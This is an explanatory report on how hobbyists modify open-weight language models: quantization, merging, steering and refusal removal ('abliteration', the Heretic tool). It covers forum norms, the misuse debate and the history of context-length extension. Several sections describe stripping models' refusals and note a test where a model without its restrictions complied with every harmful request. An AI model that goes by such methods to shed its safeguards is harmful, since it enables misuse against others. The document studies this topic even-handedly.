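# How hobbyists modify open-weight AI models: norms, tools and the spread of techniques

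## What does it mean to modify an open-weight model, and where is it done?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone who downloads the weights can also change them and share the result. Since early 2023, a large and mostly informal community has been doing this with language models, which read and write text. Members blend models, stop them from refusing requests, adjust their style, shrink them to fit on a home computer, and publish the results for strangers to use. Much of this happens in public on a few websites, especially Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

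Open weights alone do not make a model open source in the strict sense, which also requires the training code and a full account of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe. Rebuilding a model from scratch requires that recipe, but altering a finished model takes only the weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that purists on the forum insist on the strict definition, while pragmatists welcome any release they can use.

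### Weights, activations and refusals

A language model produces text by arithmetic. Software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights, largely by multiplication, and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay the same for every user and input, but the activations differ with each input and exist only while the model runs.

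Developers set a model's weights by training. In the first and longest stage, they train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions. Developers teach refusals mostly at this stage, training the model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Refusals come from the same weights as everything else the model does, so a person who has the weights can alter how the model refuses. Companies that run models as online services often add separate filters as well, but those stay on the company's servers when someone downloads the model.

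Hobbyists fine-tune too. Training needs several times as much memory as running a model, because the software has to keep track of how each weight should change, so many people freeze the original and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits alongside it. The published model they start from is the base model. (Researchers often keep that term for a model that has had only the first stage of training. Here it means whatever the modifier started from.)

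### Quantization, or who can run what

Memory is the main obstacle for anyone working at home. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, so a model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 GB. That is more than consumer graphics cards hold. Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model takes about 13.5 GB, which fits on a good gaming card or a well-equipped laptop. The rounding makes the model less accurate, usually only slightly at first and more as the number of bits falls.

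Real files are somewhat larger. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, lists the full version of Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 55.6 GB and a version labelled as 4-bit at 16.8 GB. The smaller file uses nearly 5 bits per weight, because such formats keep some weights at higher precision and store the scaling factors that undo the rounding. On Willison's computer, this version produced about 26 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Size is a poorer guide to ability than it once was. Alibaba's developers reported that this 27-billion-weight model beat their previous open flagship, whose files take up 807 GB, on all the major coding benchmarks.

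Quantized models usually reach home computers as GGUF files. The format packs the weights and the information needed to run them into one file, and it comes from llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary machines. In May 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), counted 176,000 public GGUF models on the site, with about 9,200 new ones a month in March and April, up from 5,100 a month over the winter. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's summer report, gives a much faster increase of 464% in seven months in repositories that declare the format. Given Delangue's count, that would mean the site gained more GGUF models than models of all kinds in the period, so some of the rise presumably reflects a change in labelling.

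People who convert other people's models in this way are redistributors. Unlike producers, they do not set out to change what a model does, but their versions are widely downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, ranks developers by downloads of models less than a year old. In the final year, lmstudio-community, an account that republishes other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio, ranked first. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

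### Merging, refusal removal and steering

Three kinds of modification matter most for this report. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Refusal removal changes a model so that it declines fewer requests, and hobbyists call the result an uncensored model. Some people do this by fine-tuning and others by editing the weights directly, and hobbyists call one family of editing methods "abliteration". Steering shifts a model's behaviour while it runs by changing its activations, not its stored weights. People share control vectors for steering, which are small files of numbers to apply to the activations.

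Refusal removal, which is easily confused with jailbreaking, changes the model itself. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. It leaves the model unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals, and a company that runs the model as a service can block the wording once it learns of it. Once someone has removed a model's refusals, everybody who downloads the modified copy gets the changed behaviour without needing a specially worded prompt. The original developer cannot take the model back. Lee and colleagues, reviewing earlier research on the risks, write that open models have no "undo button".

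### The places

The models are hosted on the Hub, Hugging Face's website. The Hub consists of repositories, which Hugging Face describes as version-controlled folders, so visitors can see what changed and when. A repository may hold a model, a dataset or a Space, which is a small application for trying a model in the browser. A model normally comes with a model card, a page where the uploader describes it. Visitors can filter the model list by file format, such as GGUF, and by the program they intend to use, such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama.

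GitHub, a site for sharing software, hosts the code for running models and for merging, fine-tuning and editing them. Its use extends far beyond this community. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count of more than 5 million AI-related projects there in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. People who would rather not deal with either site can use Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Its makers maintain an online library of models packaged for it.

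Hobbyists discuss models on other sites, including Reddit and Discord. Members of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA compare new releases, ask for help with hardware and announce what they have made. The forum is named after a Meta model but now covers every model that people can run on their own machines. Conversations on Discord, a chat service divided into separate servers, are smaller and faster, and often centre on a single tool or a group of model makers. Search engines do not index those chats, and researchers have studied them much less than Reddit or the Hub.

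### From LLaMA to the present

Volunteers were building open language models before modifying them became a common hobby. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, trace the trend to EleutherAI, a research group that formed on a Discord server to make an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT. It published a training dataset in December 2020 and the model GPT-Neo in March 2021. BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 volunteers from over 70 countries, followed in July 2022. It had 176 billion weights and needed about 350 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, far more than any home machine had.

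The change came with LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within about two weeks copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. Programmers soon had the smallest version, which had 7 billion weights, running in quantized form on laptops. The r/LocalLLaMA archive that Lee and colleagues analysed begins on 10 March 2023. That July, Meta published LLaMA 2 openly, though its licence limited some uses.

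For the next year and a half Meta's models were the usual starting point. Then Chinese developers took over much of the field, helped by the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads, ahead of American ones. Licences also played a part. Alibaba publishes much of its Qwen family under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute a work, even commercially, while Meta and Google long attached their own terms. Google has since released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and in August 2026 Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that Willison ran from an 18 GB file.

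Leading open-weight models reach the scores of closed models two to five months later, though they trail badly on some scientific tasks, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. In one test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both open, each solved 69% of the problems, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. Few hobbyists can run models that large. Z.ai and Moonshot, which make the two open models, publish almost nothing below 70 billion weights, and the largest open model of 2026 has 2.78 trillion, which take up about 1,400 GB even at 4 bits each. A person with one good graphics card is therefore working with a smaller model that is further behind the best closed ones.

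The Hub has grown roughly ninefold since Osborne and colleagues counted 348,181 models on it for their 2024 paper. By the end of November 2026 it had more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. Hugging Face reported 13 million users for 2025. But most of the models are rarely downloaded. As of the summer report, 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times ever, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Osborne and colleagues found nearly the same concentration when the Hub was much smaller. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of how many modified models people use, though it does reflect how easy publishing has become.

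The forum is much smaller, though in April 2025 it ranked in the top 1% of Reddit communities by size. After removing automated posts and trivial remarks, Lee and colleagues had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from up to 30 January 2025, by 61,408 commenters. These counts leave out people who read but never comment. In the threads the researchers sampled for close reading, the median commenter appeared once.

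### Which models people modify

Qwen has by far the most derivatives, meaning models that others have built from it. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research. That is 2.6 times the total for Meta and 4.7 times the total for the Llama models alone. Google came second with 82,506. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models, came third. Many of those copies are of Qwen models, so the ranking if anything understates Qwen's lead. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Four more months at that pace would bring the total to about 175,000, in line with the figure of more than 170,000 that 凤凰网 took from the autumn report.

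Other counts of Qwen derivatives are larger. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000, and Hugging Face's spring count rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. Even the conservative counts include many models that are not modified in any interesting sense. The summer report found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them by Qwen itself. If the derivative count includes those conversions, they make up almost a fifth of it, and GGUF is only one of several repackaging formats.

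The totals are also cumulative, so they lag behind what people are working on in a given month. Hugging Face estimated in its spring report that engagement with a new open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, gathered likes faster than any earlier model on the site, and Qwen's Collections page already lists its successors in the Qwen4 series.

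## Who takes part, and what do they regard as good conduct?

Hobbyists lose interest in a new model after a few weeks, but their forums have lasted for years. Most of what researchers know about the members comes from a single study, in which Lee and colleagues analysed one forum, r/LocalLLaMA, from March 2023 to January 2025. Their archive held more than 780,000 posts and comments, too many to read, so they used software to find the threads relevant to their questions.

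A topic-modelling program, which groups texts of similar meaning, sorted the posts into 56 topics. The researchers selected 23 topics, added posts from the many that fitted no topic, and read the threads with the most comments. They left out threads that were only about closed models, operating-system trouble or particular hardware. They report a final sample of 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one passage and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another, without explaining the difference.

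One researcher labelled the comments by theme and discussed the labels with the others in regular meetings, a common method in interpretive research. Nobody else labelled the comments independently, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have found the same themes. The study also used the busiest threads, which favours subjects that people like to argue about. It is therefore better evidence of what members say and do than of how many of them say or do it.

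### The members

Lee and colleagues describe a mixture of casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. Little else is known about them. Reddit's users tend to be young and male, and 99% of those who wrote on the forum had no flair, the label beside a username that might show a person's role. Some sell fine-tuned models or set up private systems for businesses, so not all of them are strictly hobbyists.

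Far fewer people publish modified models than discuss them, at least where refusal removal is concerned. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, identified at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts that had published an uncensored model of their own between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 61% had published exactly one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged such models, and only 24% of the producers did both. More than 61,000 people commented on r/LocalLLaMA during the period Lee and colleagues studied. The publishers and commenters may not overlap much, but the difference in size suggests that most participants discuss and use models that somebody else has changed.

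Membership has grown quickly since the study ended. r/LocalLLM, a separate Reddit forum on nearly the same subject, has about 279,000 members, of whom about 182,000 joined in the past year, according to *About r/LocalLLM*, a page in The Hive Index's directory of online communities. That means the forum almost tripled in size. Figures for r/LocalLLaMA itself are less certain. tokenfeed's *rlocalllama hits 500k users launches discord for the serious crowd*, an undated automated news item, reports that the forum passed 500,000 members, while another item on the same site gives a figure of about 300,000.

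According to *local llms are ready for real work* in The Lurk Report, a newsletter about the forum, the discussions have also changed, and regulars had moved past asking whether a model would run on their machines. They wanted to know whether it could replace a hosted coding agent, and whether to let an agent run commands on a computer they cared about. Lee and colleagues' findings describe the forum before most of these newcomers arrived, and the newcomers may have different habits.

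### Why they run their own models

Many members want a model that stays the same. One, who had used ChatGPT since its public beta, complained that updates had broken established workflows countless times. A model stored on a home computer changes only when its owner replaces it. The user's data also stays on that computer. One member was working on a tool to let therapy patients talk through their problems, and needed it to run locally to keep the conversations private.

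People who already own the hardware can experiment cheaply because running it costs little. One member worked out that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Buying hardware may not save money, though. Another member calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model nonstop for six years before it paid for itself against OpenAI's prices.

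Members also resent filters they consider paternalistic and would rather set their own limits, for uses that range from horror stories to erotic role-play. One compared a model restricted for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some defend erotic role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Others believe that training a model to avoid sexual or offensive text makes it reason worse.

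This last motive matters most for safety, but it takes up a small part of the sampled discussion. Lee and colleagues applied labels about building and tinkering 284 times, about cost 144 times and about privacy 129 times. They applied labels about censorship 34 times and about role-play 42 times, and some of the role-play comments are critical. The choice of threads affects all these counts, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they don't support the idea that people join the forum mainly to get rid of refusals.

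Some of the motives have weakened since. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026), an academic who works with jihadi propaganda, describes spending £1,500 on two used graphics cards in 2024. He hoped for lower costs, safe handling of sensitive material and models fine-tuned for special tasks. Two years later he called the effort "a bit of a failure". The best model his cards can run at a decent speed manages perhaps 70% of the tasks he uses agents for, but he cannot always tell beforehand which ones. He now uses an open-weight model hosted in somebody else's data centre for almost everything. Large open-weight models hosted this way cost between a tenth and a twentieth as much as the commercial flagships. If others do the same, the people who still run models at home will increasingly be those who care more about privacy, control or filters than about money.

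Members disagree about what openness means, though the disagreement has little effect on what they build. Some purists hold to the strict definition because they take openness to mean being able to reproduce a result. Other purists reason from software licences. They compare weights to the icons of an open-source program, which can be left out as long as users are free to supply their own, so in their view only the code that runs the model has to be open. One pragmatist called the source of a language model "economically useless" because so few people could afford to train it again. Pragmatists also point out that the commercial limits in a licence like Meta's rarely affect an individual, and their view suits a hobby that starts from finished models.

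### How unfinished work gets finished

Projects on the forum often start out incomplete. A member posts a model, a dataset or a tool, others say what is missing, and someone, not necessarily the original poster, supplies it. Lee and colleagues' clearest example is WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model that one member released together with a new training method. The member could not afford to train it at larger sizes. Commenters asked for versions with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and several members then donated computing power to train those and a 30-billion-weight version. They shared the results in various quantized formats.

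Members also contributed tests and tools. When one member measured how much quality a model lost under different methods of quantization, others added results until the comparison covered versions from 8 bits down to 4. Updates to llama.cpp kept breaking people's setups, so an experienced member started KoboldCpp, a separate version meant to be more stable. A discussion of how to evaluate systems that let a model look things up in documents led a contributor to write AutoRAG, a toolkit for building and testing such systems.

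Such outcomes are probably unusual. In the sampled comments, members asked for more detail about a project 100 times and suggested something for a future release 87 times. They donated computing power or money five times and added to somebody else's test results four times. Most requests presumably went no further. But WizardVicunaLM shows that a published method and enough interest can suffice even when the person with the idea lacks the resources to carry it out at scale. That person's resources are therefore a poor guide to how far a technique will go.

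### What members praise and complain about

Several of the forum's norms can be inferred from how members treat each other's work, though Lee and colleagues did not set out to list them. Members expect people to release what they build, not just demonstrate it. The makers of PocketPal, a phone app for running language models, and of a local voice assistant both held back their code at first and released it after commenters showed strong interest. A demonstration without code gets attention, but others can't check it or build on it.

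Members regard criticism as normal and expect makers to act on it. They accuse each other of reporting only flattering benchmarks, and they say so when a much-praised model fails their own tests. The original poster usually responds by running new evaluations or improving the model. Commenters also object to how tools treat their users, and one told a developer that a program should collect usage data only from people who have agreed to it.

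Members especially value tools that outlast any one model. They backed GGUF because changes of file format had kept breaking their software, and they praise programs that work with new models as they come out. One llama.cpp developer argued that more than enough people were training models and too few were improving the software around them. Members thank and publicly praise those who do this less glamorous work, including people who compile test results or clean up datasets. They disagree more about licence terms and about how to credit the makers of models that go into a new one.

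Growth has brought advertising and machine-written filler, which these habits did not cover. AI Radar's *A Cleaner Environment for On-Premise LLMs*, an undated summary of a moderator's post, describes a minimum reputation score for posting and an automatic filter that removes offending posts at once. Self-promotion was reportedly the most common violation. The details need confirmation from the forum itself.

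All these norms concern how people share their work and how well it performs. None of the labels that Lee and colleagues used for responses to projects covers objections to what a model might be used for, although the sampled threads include announcements of uncensored models. Such objections may have come up elsewhere on the forum or been given another label. But if members had regularly raised them in response to new work, they would probably have had their own label.

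### The argument over misuse

Most members who discussed misuse did not accept it as a reason to restrict models. One asked whether lacking a language model had ever stopped people from scamming others. The argument was that there will always be bad actors, so rules about models cannot solve the problem. Some members suspected that large companies promote safety rules to keep out competitors. They also objected to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, because it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, which nobody can do with copies on other people's computers.

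They also warned that if trusted sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub could no longer carry certain models, people would get them through worse channels. One member contrasted those sites with "a random torrent", a file from an anonymous file-sharing network. The worry is reasonable, since two of the sampled threads were about the security risks of GGUF files. Copies of LLaMA had also already spread by torrent in 2023.

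It is uncertain how widely members hold these views. Lee and colleagues write that members saw little risk of misuse, yet they labelled 14 comments as expressing high perceived risk and 14 as expressing low perceived risk. Their example of high perceived risk concerns companies that sell AI companions, not the misuse of open-weight models. The numbers are also too small to show a consensus.

Critics of unrestricted release urge caution because it is irreversible, so a mistake stays in circulation. Community members accept that it is irreversible, and some use this in their favour, arguing that companies make later laws unenforceable by publishing weights. 10a Labs found that the uncensored models in its survey had been repackaged 2.4 times each on average, so when one copy disappears, others remain available under different accounts.

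Critics also argue that effort matters. Fraud existed before language models, but there might be less of it without them, and someone who would not bother to remove a model's refusals may well download a copy from which another person has already removed them. Removing refusals has also become easier. It required a working knowledge of how language models function internally until late 2025, when the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published Heretic, a program that automates the process. Before its release, producers were publishing about 89 new uncensored models a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month.

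Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports both sides of this argument. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from offering such models to everybody. Weidmann replies that removing refusals turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for abliteration, feels "a bit torn". Stokel-Walker also reports Anthropic's finding that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safety restrictions were removed. These tests did not measure how often people use such models for attacks.

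The two sides disagree about how much harm modified models add beyond what people would do anyway, and counting the models cannot settle that. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, gathered 17,104 candidate language models from Hugging Face, but the search terms included "NSFW" and "lewd", so the total probably includes many models meant for erotic fiction. 10a Labs came closer by looking at how such models are used. It found 1,643 applications on GitHub that run on or recommend uncensored models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. However, a language model did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy. It labelled all the other applications ambiguous and none harmless. The applications averaged about seven stars each (GitHub's version of likes), so most probably have few users.

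Better evidence would come from investigations of real attacks and frauds that record which model the culprits used, if any, and whether somebody had removed its refusals. If most culprits used jailbroken commercial services, or no AI at all, the members' case would be much stronger. Researchers could also run an experiment in which unskilled people attempt the same harmless stand-in for a harmful task, some with a modified model, some with the original and some with only a search engine, and compare how many in each group succeed.

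The arrival of Heretic allows another test. A jump in abuse soon afterwards, beyond what better models would explain, would support the critics' view. So far there are figures only for applications, and these had begun to rise faster in mid-2025, some months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs connect the rise with Ollama, which made models easier to run. If abuse has followed the same course, the critics are right that effort matters, but the effort of getting a model to run may matter more than the effort of removing its refusals. Testing the members' warning about torrents would require a different kind of study, which would follow a model's users after a site removed the model and count how many looked for it elsewhere.

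## How does a technique pass between forums, Discord groups, code and research papers?

A hobbyist with a new technique can announce it on Reddit, discuss it on Discord, publish code on GitHub, upload a finished model to Hugging Face or write a paper. Techniques that spread widely usually appear in several of these places, in a different form in each. Anyone who follows only one of them can easily misdate a technique or credit the wrong inventor.

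### What each channel carries

Reddit carries announcements, early results and requests for help. Its posts stay online, search engines index them, and researchers can collect them in bulk. Lee and colleagues downloaded the r/LocalLLaMA archive through a service called Arctic Shift and checked it against a second copy shared as a torrent. To protect members' privacy, they left out everything that people had deleted, so their data doesn't include claims withdrawn that way.

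People use GitHub and Hugging Face differently, although both sites attach discussion pages to the files they store. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million repositories from each site and found over 100 times more interaction on GitHub. GitHub users mostly report bugs and suggest features, while Hugging Face users ask how to use a model and discuss how well it performs. Of the people who contributed changes to models, 98.9% either belonged to the organisation that had published the model or worked for Hugging Face.

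Much of this is because changes to a model are harder to review than changes to code. If an outsider changes ten lines of a program, the owner can read them before accepting them. A fine-tuned model may differ from the original in billions of numbers that nobody can read, so its maker publishes it as a separate model. Ye and Zhou's interviews also point to the cost of training and to company strategy. Their sample covers every kind of publisher, and hobbyists may behave somewhat differently.

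Papers take longest to appear, but they contain explanations, controlled comparisons and references to earlier work, which forum posts often lack. Discord is the fastest channel and the hardest to look things up in later. The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Channel | Mostly carries | Usual speed | Can people find it later? | Can researchers study it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Announcements, early results, troubleshooting | Hours | Yes, unless someone deletes it | Yes, in bulk |
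| Discord | Conversation, troubleshooting, unfinished ideas | Minutes | Only by searching inside each server | With difficulty |
| GitHub | Code, bug reports, fixes | Days | Yes, with a date for every change | Yes, in bulk |
| Hugging Face | Finished models, questions about using them | Days | Yes, with a date for every change | Yes, in bulk |
| Papers | Explanations, controlled comparisons | Weeks to months | Yes, with references | Yes |

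### Longer context in the summer of 2023

One technique passed through nearly all the public channels within about three months, and its spread is unusually well documented. It extends a model's context length, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The first LLaMA models could handle 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, which is too few for a long conversation or report.

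LLaMA tracks word order with a method called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. In each layer, the software pairs up some of the numbers that represent a token and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart the tokens are. If a model was trained on only 2,048 positions, its training didn't include some of the angles used at later positions, and its output soon becomes nonsense past that point.

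The remedy is to squeeze the positions together. To fit 8,192 tokens into a model trained on 2,048, the software divides every position by four, so token 6,000 gets position 1,500 and token 6,001 gets position 1,500.25. All the positions then fall within the range the model was trained on, and a short round of fine-tuning adapts the model to the fractional positions.

A hobbyist who goes by kaiokendev found this trick while training SuperHOT, a set of adapters for LLaMA. After several ideas from published papers failed, kaiokendev restarted the positions from zero after 2,048, and the 13-billion-weight LLaMA stayed coherent well beyond 3,000 tokens. Giving the same position to several tokens in a row worked better. That led kaiokendev to multiply the positions by one quarter, which takes one line of code. kaiokendev chose a quarter because OpenAI kept raising its models' context lengths fourfold.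 The trick was already attracting attention when kaiokendev published the unfinished notes behind it, with a warning to expect mistakes.

Researchers at Meta had meanwhile reached the same formula, which they called position interpolation. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, June 2023) reports that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with squeezed positions were enough to extend a model's usable context from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on longer texts reached only 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 steps.

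Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On texts of 8,192 tokens, the unmodified 7-billion-weight LLaMA had a perplexity above 1,000. Squeezing the positions brought this below 20 without training. Fine-tuning then brought it to 6.95, slightly better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens.

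Chen and colleagues at Meta learned of kaiokendev's work just before they released their paper. They cite the blog post, a thread about it on r/LocalLLaMA and a discussion on llama.cpp's GitHub page. They also note that hobbyists seemed to get good results by training only an adapter. On 27 June kaiokendev updated the blog post to recommend the paper and express surprise at the coincidence. Kaiokendev and the Meta team therefore seem to have found the method independently.

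Meta's researchers contributed a theoretical explanation and tested the method on models of up to 65 billion weights, using as many as 128 data-centre graphics processors. The hobbyists got the method to users sooner, and by 27 June TheBloke, a well-known redistributor, had published 8,192-token versions of 13 families of community models.

### From Reddit posts to a paper

A user called bloc97 posted the next improvement on r/LocalLLaMA around the end of June. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning. Squeezing all positions equally makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The fastest pair of numbers normally turns by about 57 degrees from one token to the next, but only about 14 after a fourfold squeeze. bloc97 left the fastest pair alone, slowed the slowest pair by the full factor of four, and the others by amounts in between.

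This requires changing only one constant, the base *b*, which LLaMA sets at 10,000. The rotation speeds fall from pair to pair according to powers of *b*. To stretch the context by a factor *s*, bloc97 replaced *b* with *b* × *s*^(*D*/(*D* − 2)), where *D* is the number of values being rotated. In LLaMA's 7-billion-weight version, *D* is 128, so a fourfold stretch raises the base to about 40,900. bloc97 called the method "NTK-aware", after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. It worked without any fine-tuning.

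Another user, emozilla, soon followed with a post on "Dynamic NTK", which adjusts the stretch to the length of the text. It applies no stretch up to 2,048 tokens and then only as much as the current length needs, so a text of 3,072 tokens gets a factor of 1.5. Reddit assigns post identifiers in sequence, so the two posts' addresses alone show which came first.

bloc97's method had a weakness. It beat position interpolation on models that nobody had fine-tuned for long texts, but did worse after fine-tuning, because it pushed some pairs slightly beyond the angles the model knew. According to EleutherAI's explanation of these methods, the repair first appeared in public as a pull request, a proposed change to a repository on GitHub. It leaves alone the pairs that turn many times within the training length, fully squeezes those that never complete a turn, and blends the two treatments for the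 rest. For LLaMA, "many" means more than 32 turns.

bloc97 sent the pull request to a repository belonging to Jeffrey Quesnelle, who is emozilla. bloc97 is Bowen Peng, the first author of the YaRN paper, which came out in September 2023. Both worked at Nous Research, a developer of open models. A third author, Enrico Shippole, had already made a long-context model called LLongMA with Quesnelle and kaiokendev. On Hugging Face, emozilla also opened a discussion titled "Work on a paper" on the page of one of kaiokendev's models. kaiokendev is not an author of the YaRN paper, but its first pages cite the SuperHOT notes next to Meta's paper.

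Peng and colleagues combined the repaired method with a small adjustment to how sharply the model focuses on particular tokens. They extended Llama 2's context from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000 in 600 steps of fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-weight version, this took 384 hours on a single data-centre processor, or the equivalent spread over several. By their figures, Meta used 640 processor-hours to extend a model of the same size to 16,000 tokens.

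They recommend the method as a replacement for position interpolation with "no downsides", and their tests support that comparison. But when they used it to extend the context of the original 7-billion-weight LLaMA sixteenfold, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 35.7% to 30.0%. Position interpolation lowered the score to 25.9%, barely above guessing.

| Step | Date | First public form | Cited by |
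|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation, by kaiokendev | By late June 2023 | Code and blog post | Chen and colleagues; Peng and colleagues |
| Position interpolation, by Meta | June 2023 | Paper | kaiokendev; Peng and colleagues |
| NTK-aware scaling, by bloc97 | About the end of June 2023 | Reddit post | Peng and colleagues |
| Dynamic NTK, by emozilla | Soon afterwards | Reddit post | Peng and colleagues |
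| The repair, by bloc97 | Summer 2023 | GitHub pull request | Peng and colleagues |

Large companies adopted the hobbyists' methods quickly, if Peng and colleagues are right. They write that Alibaba's Qwen 7B used Dynamic NTK, and that Meta's Code Llama, released shortly before their paper, used NTK-aware scaling with the base raised to 1 million. The link to Code Llama is less certain, because Meta's developers called their method "adjusted base frequency" and changing one constant is simple enough for two groups to think of separately, as had just happened with position interpolation. Someone searching Meta's paper for "NTK" could also miss the connection because of the new name.

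The names used to credit people also change. *PoSE* (2023), which presents another method for extending context, credits position interpolation partly to kaiokendev, by username, and NTK scaling to "Peng & Quesnelle", the surnames of bloc97 and emozilla. A reader who didn't know this could take position interpolation for a hobbyist's invention and NTK scaling for an academic one.

*Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, still describes stretching rotary embeddings as a prominent way to reach longer contexts. Contexts have also become much longer. *How LLMs Scaled from 512 to 2M Context* (Arora, 2025) gives a length of 2 million tokens for xAI's Grok-4-fast, and Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens* explains how to train a model on a single text of more than a million tokens.

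### Collaboration away from the public sites

There is little public record of how Peng, Quesnelle, Shippole and kaiokendev went from separate posts to joint work. Such gaps are common, and Osborne and colleagues point out that much open-source activity takes place outside repositories, where quantitative researchers cannot see it. In their snapshot of Hugging Face, 89% of developers had no collaborators within the model repositories, but this kind of count could easily miss kaiokendev's collaboration with the other three.

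For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects, ranging from Meta's Llama to volunteer groups. At least seven of the projects listed Discord among their channels, and only two listed Reddit. Others relied on Slack, mailing lists or shared documents.

The developers described a good deal of cooperation that outsiders would not have seen at the time. Some projects gave trusted partners unfinished models to test. AI Singapore, which makes models for Southeast Asian languages, worked with the teams behind Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The National Library of Norway needed some of Hugging Face's code in a different programming framework, and the two organisations sent versions back and forth until it worked. Other users benefited from the finished code too, but they could not tell from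 it how much private discussion had gone into it.

Private contact did not remove every obstacle. A developer at EleutherAI said that outsiders rarely contributed to its training software because the work required so much expertise. Some organisations treated their training methods as trade secrets, and others hesitated to share datasets that had cost them a lot to prepare.

Linåker and colleagues chose mature projects, so their findings may not carry over to people who modify models at home. A hobbyist has no formal partners and usually less to coordinate. But hobbyists also need somewhere to try out an idea before they risk their reputation on it, and a small Discord group suits that better than a forum with hundreds of thousands of readers.

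### Discord and the date of first use

None of the studies cited here measures what happens on Discord or follows a single technique from one site to another. Linåker and colleagues asked developers which channels they used, but did not analyse the conversations there. To study conversations on Discord, researchers would usually have to join each server and agree with its members on what they may quote. If the owner deletes a server, its message history is also lost.

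People may use a technique long before it leaves a public trace. The earliest date found on Reddit, GitHub or Hugging Face is therefore the latest possible date of first use, and treating it as the actual date can make the technique seem newer than it is.

Dating a technique's first use from its public announcement makes hobbyists look slower to adopt research than they are, and makes the technique seem to spread faster afterwards than it does. Suppose a paper comes out on 1 March, a Discord group gets its method working on 10 March, someone announces this on Reddit on 10 April, and the method is in wide use by 10 June. Hobbyists took 9 days to pick up the research, but going by the public record they took 40. The method then took 92 days to go from first use to wide use, but appears to have taken 61.

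The hidden period probably varies, so adding a fixed number of days to every estimate would not correct for it. People may keep a technique private for longer if they expect objections to it, as some might with refusal removal. The period may also have changed over the years. If model makers have moved their early discussions from Reddit to Discord, a researcher who reads only Reddit could conclude that they have fewer new ideas.

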